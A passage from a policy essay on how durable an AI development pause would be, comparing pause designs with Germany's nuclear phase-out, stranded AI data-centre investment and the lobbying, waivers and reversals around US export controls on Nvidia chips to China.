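The six-month version would be the easiest to outlast. Companies could concentrate on blocking the first extension instead of fighting the law itself. To make the pause last five years, legislators would have to extend it nine times. If each extension had a 90 percent chance of passing, the pause would have a 39 percent chance of lasting that long.

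Under the superintelligence ban, the fading attention that Downs described would do less harm, because lifting the ban would require public support, which a bored public would not give. But the ban has no effect until somebody decides that a system would be superintelligent, and a company could deny that about every model it trained. Someone would also have to judge when scientists had reached a consensus, and the companies employ many of the scientists. A legislature could also drop the conditions for lifting the ban whenever it had the votes.

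Amodei's short default matches his aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, his objection is to stopping unilaterally, and a treaty could address it.

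American drug law once had a waiting period much like the one Amodei wants. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied, unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the evidence that thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, was safe. She kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, and companies have since had to wait for the FDA's approval. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants AI rules to be as compulsory as those for aviation and drugs, but his waiting period resembles the law that Congress replaced.

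The default also decides who benefits from a weak agency. If an administration emptied the agency's offices, as the Trump administration tried to do at the consumer bureau in 2025, the waiting periods under Amodei's rule would still expire on schedule. Under an approval rule, an empty office would approve nothing, so the companies would want it staffed. Drug makers were in a similar position in 1992, when they agreed to pay the FDA fees so that it could hire more reviewers.

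### The case against an indefinite default

Legislators are more willing to vote for something temporary. The assault weapons ban passed the House by two votes with a sunset clause that ended it after ten years, and it might well have failed without that clause. A pause that would last three times as long as a temporary one is better to propose only if it is more than a third as likely to pass. If the first few years matter most, because safety research has the most catching up to do then, the case for the temporary version is stronger.

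An indefinite pause could also last too long. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so a ban that required proof might never end, and people would go without whatever medicines and wealth the technology could have produced. Ending a long pause could also be dangerous, because chips and training methods would have kept improving and the first training run afterward could produce a sudden jump in capability. That would give officials a reason to extend the pause again. The farmers who wanted to trade with Cuba were still fighting a Cold War policy about ten years after the Cold War had ended. One Cuban-American lobbyist told the researchers in 2001 that he expected dramatic change within a year if the government stayed patient.

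These objections are serious, but they apply most strongly to conditions that nobody can meet. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu and two other viruses more dangerous until it had a policy for reviewing them. It finished the policy in December 2017 and lifted the halt. The government could meet that condition itself, which made ending the halt realistic but also easy. An AI pause could set a condition between that and universal scientific agreement, such as a published safety test that an independent laboratory had to confirm.

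Congress has used a compromise between automatic expiry and permanence before. When it approved US membership in the World Trade Organization, it let its members force a vote on withdrawal every five years, but US membership would continue if they did nothing. The House voted against withdrawal by 363 to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. An AI pause on those terms would get a regular public review, and its opponents would need the votes to end it, though they could save their lobbying money for each vote.

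## German reactors and AI data centers: capital a halt would strand

How hard companies fought those votes would depend partly on what they had already built. An investment becomes a stranded asset if it loses much of its value early because rules, technology or demand change. Germany deliberately stranded its nuclear reactors, and their owners spent two decades seeking more operating time and then compensation.

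### The reactor owners' bargain

In 1998 the Social Democrats and the Greens formed a German government that wanted to end nuclear power. The Greens threatened to curtail the reactors' licences without compensation unless the owners agreed to a timetable, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany* (2024), an industry account. A deal in June 2000 allowed the 19 operating reactors to generate 2,623 billion kilowatt-hours from the start of that year, or an average life of 32 years, when the industry had wanted 35. The deal also barred new reactors, and in return the government promised not to interfere with the old ones for political reasons. Parliament wrote these terms into law in 2002.

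The utilities gave up little by renouncing new reactors, since the last one had opened in 1989. They could also move an older reactor's electricity allowance to a newer one. The owner of Mülheim-Kärlich, which had not run since 1988 because of a licensing dispute, got an allowance for that reactor in return for dropping its claims against the state government.

The opposition Christian Democrats and Free Democrats promised to undo the law, and they won power in 2009. The utilities wanted reactors to run for 40 years and eventually 60. Running them for 60 years would have earned the four companies at least €100 billion in extra gross profit, and the government wanted more than half of it. After a year of bargaining, the government gave older reactors eight more years and newer ones 14, in exchange for a fuel tax expected to raise €2.3 billion a year. Some 40,000 people protested in Berlin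 (Clean Energy Wire, 2021). The ban on new reactors stayed, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany* by BASE, the federal nuclear waste office.

Up to this point the case fits the prediction well. The owners waited eight years for a friendly government and then got the rule loosened. But the extension, passed in December 2010, lasted about three months.

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami hit the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted down. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel's government suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes it had just passed and ordered the seven oldest reactors shut. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. In May the government's own safety commission reported that German reactors were basically sound. At the end of June, parliament's lower house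 still voted 513 to 79 to close them all by 2022.

Few Americans connected the bank failures of 2023 to the easing of bank rules in 2018. Germans readily linked Fukushima to the extension of reactor lifetimes because the accident involved the same technology, the government had granted the extension only months earlier, and the Greens had campaigned against nuclear power for about thirty years. An AI accident would probably have a similar effect only if it happened soon after a government had loosened a pause and if a party or movement was already there to blame the change.

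### What the courts made Germany pay

The owners sued, but in 2016 Germany's highest court found the phase-out mostly lawful. *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016) summarizes the ruling. The court held that the closures were not expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything. Legislators could react to Fukushima even though it revealed no new danger in German reactors, because they may consider whether the public is willing to accept a risky technology. The owners also had no right to the profits they would have made from the 2010 extension, which politicians had granted and the companies had done nothing to earn.

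But the court ordered a remedy for two kinds of loss. RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use all the electricity allowances granted in 2002 as part of a bargain. Some owners had also invested in their reactors between December 8, 2010, and March 16, 2011, when the law encouraged such investment.

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* put the cost at up to €1 billion. The law was to take effect once the European Commission approved it or gave a binding statement that it didn't need approval. The Commission sent only an informal letter, so Federal Constitutional Court (2020) found that the law had never taken effect and that legislators still had to act.

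In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay nuclear plant operators €2.428 billion, and the companies dropped their lawsuits. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million, while EnBW and E.ON shared the rest, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*. The companies had put their losses at €19 billion, according to Energy Transition's *Nuclear phaseout*, so the settlement covered about an eighth of that. They got more from a separate case in 2017, when the constitutional court struck down the nuclear fuel tax and the government had to refund about €6.3 billion plus interest.

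The courts also rewarded companies that fought early. EnBW claimed €261 million for the 2011 shutdown of two reactors, but a court in Bonn rejected the claim because the company had not immediately used every legal means to prevent the shutdown. Under a similar rule, even a company that wanted good relations with the government would have to sue as soon as an AI pause began to protect its claim to compensation. Foreign owners may be able to seek arbitration instead. Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, also sought €4.7 billion from Germany before a World Bank arbitration body under an energy treaty.

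The last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022, but Russia had cut gas supplies after invading Ukraine. The Free Democrats, by then in a coalition with the Greens, wanted the reactors to run well into 2024, according to DW's *Germany and nuclear power*. Chancellor Olaf Scholz let them run without new fuel until April 15, 2023, when they closed. This time the pressure for an extension came mainly from politicians. The utilities had already settled, and E.ON's chief executive had said that no business-minded company would invest in nuclear power.

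Germany's phase-out survived a change of government, an energy crisis and a decade of lawsuits, but it had two advantages that an AI pause would lack. The reactors were old, and their owners also sold electricity from other sources. The closures were also hard to reverse, whereas a company could return its chips to training within weeks.

American courts would approach compensation differently. Under a test from a 1978 Supreme Court case about Grand Central Terminal, judges weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. Owners of data centers that could still run existing models would probably have a weak claim. They would have a better one if officials had urged them to build, which is roughly what the German court decided about the winter of 2010. A government considering a pause could limit such claims by warning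 investors early, but the warning might set off a rush to build before the deadline.

### Spending and debt on AI data centers

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, mostly on chips and data centers. Moody's, a credit rating agency, expects a slightly larger group of companies to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*.

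Until recently the biggest companies could pay for most of this from their profits. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in; a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports these figures, citing the Financial Times. Borrowing has grown to match. A Federal Reserve measure of new debt tied to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October 2026, up from $130 billion in all of 2023, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

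Much of the obligation does not appear as debt on the companies' books. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common arrangement in which a separate company, often a joint venture, buys or builds the data center and borrows from private lenders. The technology company owns a small share of that company, signs a long lease, and sometimes guarantees part of the project's value. Moody's put such leases, purchase commitments and guarantees at about $2.8 trillion for the five largest US firms, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). An analyst at S&P, another rating agency, thought there was probably more that he could not see, according to iTnews' *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*.

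These figures are larger than the losses a pause could cause, because many of the commitments would buy useful computing with or without new models. The financial strain also varies widely between companies. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over in the third quarter. Oracle has $288 billion in data center leases that have not started, with terms of 15 to 19 years, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* (2026). S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July to the lowest investment grade. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, spent about a quarter of its revenue on interest in the second quarter.

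### Why an idle chip loses more than an idle reactor

AI hardware has a useful life of only four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). If a government halts a reactor for two years when it has 20 left, the reactor loses a tenth of its remaining output if its closing date is fixed. Under the German allowances of 2002, which counted electricity rather than years, it would lose none. The owner would earn the money later, and a kilowatt-hour from an old reactor sells for as much as one from a new reactor.

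A new chip that lasts five years loses 40 percent of its working life in a two-year halt. It loses a larger share of its income, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity and so push down the rent older ones earn. If that rent falls 30 percent a year, a chip earns about 61 percent of its lifetime income in its first two years.

Amazon expects to invest about $220 billion in 2026. If half of that buys chips with a five-year life, the chips will lose about $22 billion in value every year, whether or not they are used. That is more than the $20 billion annual loss in the first section's worked example.

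A worldwide pause would reduce this loss, because companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy newer chips, and older chips would keep their value longer. A pause in only one country would not have that effect.

Lenders have a related problem. About 61 percent of the debt that the largest cloud companies issued in 2026 runs for more than seven years, and 28 percent for more than 20, according to *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a summary of a report by the rating agency Fitch. Some of that money pays for long-lasting buildings and power lines, but chips bought with the rest will be obsolete long before the bonds come due.

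### What a training pause would strand

A pause on training alone would leave few chips idle, because most could switch to running existing models. Buildings, land and power connections would keep most of their value.

Part of the investment would still lose value. The largest training clusters have expensive equipment that links tens of thousands of chips, but running a model rarely requires so many at once. Unfinished data centers planned for future models might have no customers. Loans and shares priced on the expectation of much better products would lose value, even if every chip stayed in use.

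The size of the loss would depend first on demand for existing models, which appears strong. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud sales grew 48 percent over the year to September and Google's more than doubled. Meta told investors that its new AI assistant needs an enormous amount of computing. But cloud sales include income from chips rented to AI developers for training, so they overstate how much business would survive a pause. Some customers may also be buying now because they expect better models soon.

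An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on demand and earlier promises. A company borrows $100 billion at 8 percent interest to buy chips that last five years, and repays about $25 billion a year. If all the chips are busy, the company earns $30 billion a year from them after paying for power and staff. Training uses 40 percent of the chips, and a pause ends that work.

| Share of the freed chips that find other work | Yearly earnings | Left after loan payments |
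|---|---|---|
| None | $18 billion | –$7 billion |
| Half | $24 billion | –$1 billion |
| All | $30 billion | $5 billion |

The company can pay its lenders if about 58 percent of the freed chips are rented out for other work. That assumes rents hold steady, but the freed chips would tend to lower them. If every chip stayed in use but rents fell by 20 percent, the company would earn $24 billion and fall $1 billion short of its loan payments.

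Suppose the company has also promised to rent a second data center for $10 billion a year, because its lenders expected demand to double. If the pause leaves that building empty, the company loses $5 billion a year even when all its existing chips are in use at the old price. If only half of the freed chips are used, the pause costs it at least $16 billion a year, assuming the second center would otherwise have covered its rent. At the rates in the first section's example, every dollar it spent on lobbying would return $16. Without the lease, and with all its chips in use, its data centers would give it no reason to lobby against the pause.

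Lenders' optimism therefore matters more than the amount already spent, and it shows signs of fading. Relative to US government debt, Meta paid about 0.9 percentage points more on a long-term bond in November than on a similar one in April. Moody's warns that the many loans coming due between 2027 and 2029 will strain weaker borrowers. If a pause began in those years, some of the companies that failed might have failed anyway, but their owners would have a strong incentive to blame the pause.

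### Fights over construction and bailouts

No law has yet stranded AI data centers, but several disputes in the United States concern what may be built and who pays if the investment fails.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 for a moratorium on building data centers and tight export controls on chips. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, opposes the bill and argues that it would crash the AI market and halt the progress that the market drives. He notes that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was sympathetic, while moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the idea within hours. Leicht thinks an alliance of the populist left and right will not find 60 senators. He also expects that if only the United States stopped building, the chips, money and engineers would eventually gather in another country.

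The second objection is serious, and it applies to any pause by one country. But Leicht overstates how much a ban on construction alone would stop. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers and fit newer chips into them, so the bill would not amount to an AI pause. It would strand unfinished projects and make finished data centers scarcer, letting their owners charge more. The burden would fall mostly on companies that still needed to build.

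Sanders has since joined Representative Greg Casar in proposing something closer to an AI pause. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. A development pause would leave some of data center owners' existing chips underused, whereas the earlier bill's construction ban would make those chips more valuable.

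In August 2026, Texas paused the grid approvals that new data centers need before they can draw power from the public network. Such a pause doesn't affect data centers that already have power, and developers that can afford their own gas turbines may get around it. Projects also face local opposition, and in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. Fitch expects that stricter rules in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, which together have more than half of planned US capacity, could delay projects in 2027.

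On October 29, 2026, progressive members of the House introduced a resolution declaring that the government should not bail out AI companies if the boom collapses. HR NEWS (2026) notes that nobody had formally proposed a bailout. The resolution could not bind a later Congress, but a credible promise not to bail out AI companies would help supporters of a pause. If lenders expect a rescue, they will lend more cheaply, companies will build more, and a later halt will strand more capital. In the opinion piece *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, Feeley (2026) argues that Washington will end up holding the risk because private lenders have accepted chips as collateral, and chips lose value quickly.

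A promise not to bail out the companies would be harder to keep during a pause than after an ordinary crash, because the government would have caused the losses and the companies could present a bailout as compensation. Pension funds and insurers, which own some of the debt, would also be more sympathetic claimants than AI companies. Germany refused most of what its utilities asked for, but refusing them never risked a financial crisis.

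### Whether the owners would fight or settle

One view is that sunk capital makes companies fight a halt harder. A company that has not built can invest elsewhere, but one that has built can recover its money only by running the plant. Since the construction is paid for, most of the income from each extra year is profit. The German utilities could expect €100 billion from keeping old reactors open and almost nothing from being allowed to build new ones, and they pressed for the extensions while giving up on new construction.

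In 2007, the economists Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud gave a related reason why declining industries lobby so much. In a growing industry, new companies enter and compete away the gains from a favorable policy. In a declining one, nobody wants to pay the cost of entry, so existing companies keep the gains. By this reasoning, AI's fast growth should make its lobbying less rewarding. But a limit on newcomers would let existing AI companies keep what they won, much as the German ban on new reactors did for existing nuclear operators.

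The deal of 2000 supports the other view, that owners will accept limits that protect what they have built. The utilities agreed to end their nuclear business eventually in return for a promise of undisturbed operation until then, and they moved against the deal only when a government offered them better terms. A company with large, finished data centers could be similarly comfortable with a construction moratorium.

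The comparison is weaker for AI because the same companies run existing data centers and plan new ones. The largest have more than $1 trillion in leases that have not yet begun, so a construction ban would disrupt their plans as well as their rivals'. They would more likely ask lawmakers to count every signed contract as an existing data center, as Germany gave an allowance to a reactor that was not running. If lawmakers agreed, a moratorium might have little effect for years.

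A training pause would divide the industry differently. Cloud companies with little debt and many ordinary customers could get through it, and some might accept it in exchange for a guarantee that they could keep running existing models. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI would lose their next product, and companies like Oracle and CoreWeave have borrowed heavily, expecting those developers to keep buying more computing. These companies would fight the pause hardest. After five or six years, chips bought before the pause would be nearly worthless, and their owners would have little left to save by ending it, but Oracle would still have a reason to fight because it would be paying rent on its new data centers into the 2040s.

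## US controls on AI chip exports: licences, redesigns and reversals

Nvidia designs most of the chips in those data centers, and since 2022 the US government has limited which of them it may sell to China. Officials fear that Chinese developers would use the best ones to catch up with American companies and strengthen China's military. These export controls are the closest existing case to an AI pause, because they restrict AI technology above a certain level of performance and most of the cost falls on Nvidia, its smaller rival AMD and a few makers of chip-manufacturing machines. But they restrict only who may buy, so Nvidia can still design faster chips every year and sell them to nearly everyone else.

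The Commerce Department sets these limits under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it decide which products need an export licence. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and issues the licences. The president's appointees can tighten or loosen the controls without a vote in Congress, and since 2022 they have done both repeatedly.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

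Restrictions on Nvidia's best chips began in August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The bureau issued a general rule that October. A chip needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. By November the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In 2023 it sold them the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip, the H100. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose success shook American stock prices in January 2025, reported training one of its models on 2,048 H800s.

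Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* explains that in October 2023 the bureau tightened the rule to catch products engineered to fall just below the old limits. The bureau dropped the data-exchange limit and relied on a score for computing performance, with stricter limits for chips that packed more performance into a given area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its type needed a licence.

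The second redesign gave Chinese customers much less than the first. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100, which scored about 15,800, while the H20 had only 15 percent of that speed, although its fast memory made it useful for running finished models. The controls therefore still had an effect despite the redesigns. Developers under an AI pause would similarly build models that scored just below the limit. That would do little harm if the limit measured the right thing, but the US took a year to correct the measure in its 2022 rule.

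### Waivers for the H20 and the H200

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide, which Nvidia publicly attacked. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese developers. Chinese companies lease about 65 percent of data center capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times.

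In April 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The administration then dropped its threat to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, according to The News International's *How one executive's alleged exposure to foreign intelligence*, but it imposed a licence requirement on the chip the same month. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. In July, after Huang met Trump again, officials promised to license the H20, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales.

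In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy the H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The controls had kept the H100 out of China since 2022. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees the bureau, defended the decision by arguing that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (quoted in Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). By that reasoning, the limit rises whenever Nvidia releases a better chip. An agency enforcing an AI pause could make the same argument for allowing a model that developers abroad had already surpassed.

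Under a January 2026 rule, the bureau reviewed licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The government also collected 25 percent. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government required the chips to enter the United States on their way to China and charged the 25 percent as an import tariff.

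Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the bureau approved 879,000, according to House committee records reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent received permission for all 150,000 chips it wanted, although the Pentagon already listed it as a Chinese military company. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of about 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

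China received far fewer chips than these approvals allowed. None had shipped by May, and Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2 percent of its revenue. On November 17 it announced that it had stopped these sales. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, so much of the restriction after Washington gave way came from China's own government.

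| Date | Step | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 | Redesign |
| October 2023 | The bureau rewrites its limits | Tightening |
| 2024 | Nvidia sells the H20 | Redesign |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | Tightening |
| May 2025 | The administration announces that it will not enforce the worldwide rule | Weak enforcement, then formal reversal in November 2026 |
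| July–August 2025 | Officials promise H20 licences for a share of revenue | Waiver |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump allows H200 sales, and a rule ends the presumption of denial | Formal reversal |
| By May 2026 | The bureau approves 879,000 chips | Waiver |
| November 2026 | The bureau restricts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Tightening, partly by redefinition |

The Glass-Steagall Act eroded through drift and reinterpretation over decades. The chip controls loosened much faster because officials could simply issue licences.

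### Nvidia's lobbying and access

Nvidia spent more than $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from less than $500,000 the year before, according to The News International. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* puts the cost of the whole campaign for China sales at $10 million and reports that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke with officials several times a day. These sums are small for a company that earned $65 billion in one quarter.

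If the licensed chips were as profitable as the rest of Nvidia's business and Nvidia bore the entire tariff, one quarter's sales to China would have earned it about $750 million. That is $75 for each dollar of the $10 million, compared with $20 in the first section's worked example. This assumes that lobbying alone secured the sales and that Nvidia could not have used the same manufacturing capacity for other customers. The second assumption is doubtful because Nvidia has a long backlog of orders. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said in November that new limits on chips rented abroad would not reduce its revenue, while the investment bank Jefferies forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Kress is right, Nvidia fought hard over sales it could largely replace. AI companies under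 a pause could not replace the model they were forbidden to train, so they would probably fight harder.

Access probably helped Nvidia more than its lobbying budget did. On a call in January 2026, Nvidia's Teter told more than a dozen officials who were drafting the H200 conditions that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang, and added, "He wants this to go fast." Teter called a requirement to identify cloud customers before shipping a deal-killer. The draft also required sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed to raise that threshold to tens of thousands. This account comes from a Semafor report summarized in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

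Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) adds that Nvidia sent the proposed conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, and that Teter relayed the Chinese companies' views to the agencies. This account relies on a House committee's summary of Teter's closed-door testimony, and it is unclear whether officials accepted any of the edits. The Commerce Department replied, correctly, that agencies have long discussed licence conditions with applicants. The Federal Reserve dealt with banks the same way in the 1980s and 1990s, and an agency that grants waivers will spend much of its time with the companies that want them.

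Kessler pressed department staff to approve H200 licences faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled new limits that Trump had approved three times, according to Caputo and Curi's *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (2026). If that report is correct, a restriction that depends on the executive can fail even when the president supports it, because any official who must sign it can delay it.

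Huang also gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom. According to The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, he told House members that the gift came before the H200 decision. The timing does not prove that the gift led to the decision.

In Congress, Nvidia mainly tried to influence what staff believed was possible. In 2025 it told them that a proposed requirement to locate exported chips would need entirely new technology, which would be easy to fool. Former staffers told Semafor that the company counted on most aides lacking the background to object, and that one committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies abroad to use its own software for tracking chips. An agency overseeing a pause would hear many such claims about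 what it could not measure, and would need engineers who could check them.

### The scandal and the defense bill

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to use the annual defense bill to give American companies first claim on advanced chips, but Nvidia and the White House got the measure removed from the final text. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, over White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026). Before the vote there was a coordinated media campaign against the bill, which one source thought had improved the bill's chances, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that most Republicans still avoided criticizing the H200 decision in public. The bill did not become law.

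On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese businesswoman close to Huang was working for Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and that investigators suspect of diverting some to China. Beijing called the accusation groundless, and Huang says he never believed she was a spy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang admitted an affair on November 8 and resigned four days later, and that the board reinstated him on November 23 after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors.

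The scandal drew attention to how the US government had enforced its export rules. In August 2025 Teter contacted the Commerce Department agents investigating Megaspeed, with Kessler's permission. They told him that discussing an open case would be "highly unusual", according to Khaleej Times. The Justice Department later took over the case. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and no charges have been made public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). In December Huang conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but insisted that the company had never knowingly allowed it.

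On November 16, only 18 days after the first report, the bureau issued a stricter interim rule, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H200s provide. Most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content to customers, and companies could be tempted to label other work this way.

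The bureau also reinterpreted an older rule that required a licence for chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China. It announced that these words had always covered data centers abroad that mainly served such a company, and it told exporters who had read them more narrowly to report their violations. An agency can therefore also widen a rule by reinterpreting it. But the same document removed the US control on exporting the trained parameters of the most powerful private AI models, because that control was part of the abandoned worldwide rule. Supporters of an AI pause would probably regret that loss more than most chip hawks would.

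Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by December 4 the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees had agreed to put three existing bills in the defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is a generation ahead of the H200. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment. Congress had not released or passed the final text, but it has passed a defense bill every year for decades. Nvidia's lobbying had defeated Banks's measure at this stage a year earlier.

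The bills would do less than the senators' speeches suggest. Trump had already refused to allow Blackwell sales, so the AI Overwatch Act would mainly turn his current policy into law, and Eastland's description suggests it would leave the H200 to case-by-case licensing. Lau and colleagues describe a November version with a permanent ban, but Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. If the final text lets the ban end after 18 months, Nvidia will be able to time its lobbying for a waiver to that date. Negotiators also softened the Match Act, so equipment makers could apply for permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a flat ban.

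The outcome resembles Germany's reversal after Fukushima more than the response to Silicon Valley Bank. People could easily connect the scandal to a recent loosening of controls, and committee chairmen and their staff, who had opposed the loosening, already had bills written. They, rather than the general public, had worked on the subject for years. Democrats had also just won majorities in both houses from January, so Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms while they still controlled Congress.

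### Other explanations for the easing

Trade bargaining with China explains some of the timing. Lutnick said in July 2025 that H20 sales were part of a deal over rare earths, metals that American manufacturers buy mostly from China, and Trump allowed the H200 after meeting President Xi Jinping that autumn. But Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 and held up the H200, which is hard to explain if it had bargained for them. The administration also issued its November rule three days before Trump's next meeting with Xi, although China threatened countermeasures. Trade talks also don't explain why Nvidia got a say in vetting thresholds.

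Huang argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, whereas a ban would give Huawei, China's leading chip maker, a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece that favors tighter controls, calls this the strongest argument against them. Beijing's conduct partly supports it, since a government that wanted to build up Huawei would keep H200s out. But American permission to sell cannot create dependence if China refuses to buy. Officials may have sincerely believed the argument, but as with the Fed's regulators after 2014, it is hard to separate sincere belief from the influence of a company that spent months promoting it.

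A third explanation is that officials doubted the controls worked. Smuggling is common. Prosecutors charged three people this year with conspiring to send China billions of dollars' worth of servers containing Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies could legally rent chips they could not buy. But Nvidia could hardly use this argument, because Huang had said in November 2025 that it had found "no diversion", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Leaks were also as good a reason to improve enforcement as to loosen the rules, and the bureau did tighten enforcement once the scandal made leaks embarrassing.

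Trade policy and the dependence argument probably made Trump willing to loosen the controls, and Nvidia's access shaped when he did it and on what terms. The administration still refused to license Blackwell chips, and the bureau approved only about a quarter of the H200-class chips that companies had asked to ship. A handful of people made these decisions, mostly in private, so the evidence can't establish how much each motive mattered.

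### What discretion would do to a pause

Executive discretion let the Biden administration respond to Nvidia's redesigns within a year and the Trump administration restrict rented chips in less than three weeks. Congress has worked on the subject for years without passing a limit of its own. A pause law that fixed every number in its text could not keep up with developers, who constantly improve their methods.

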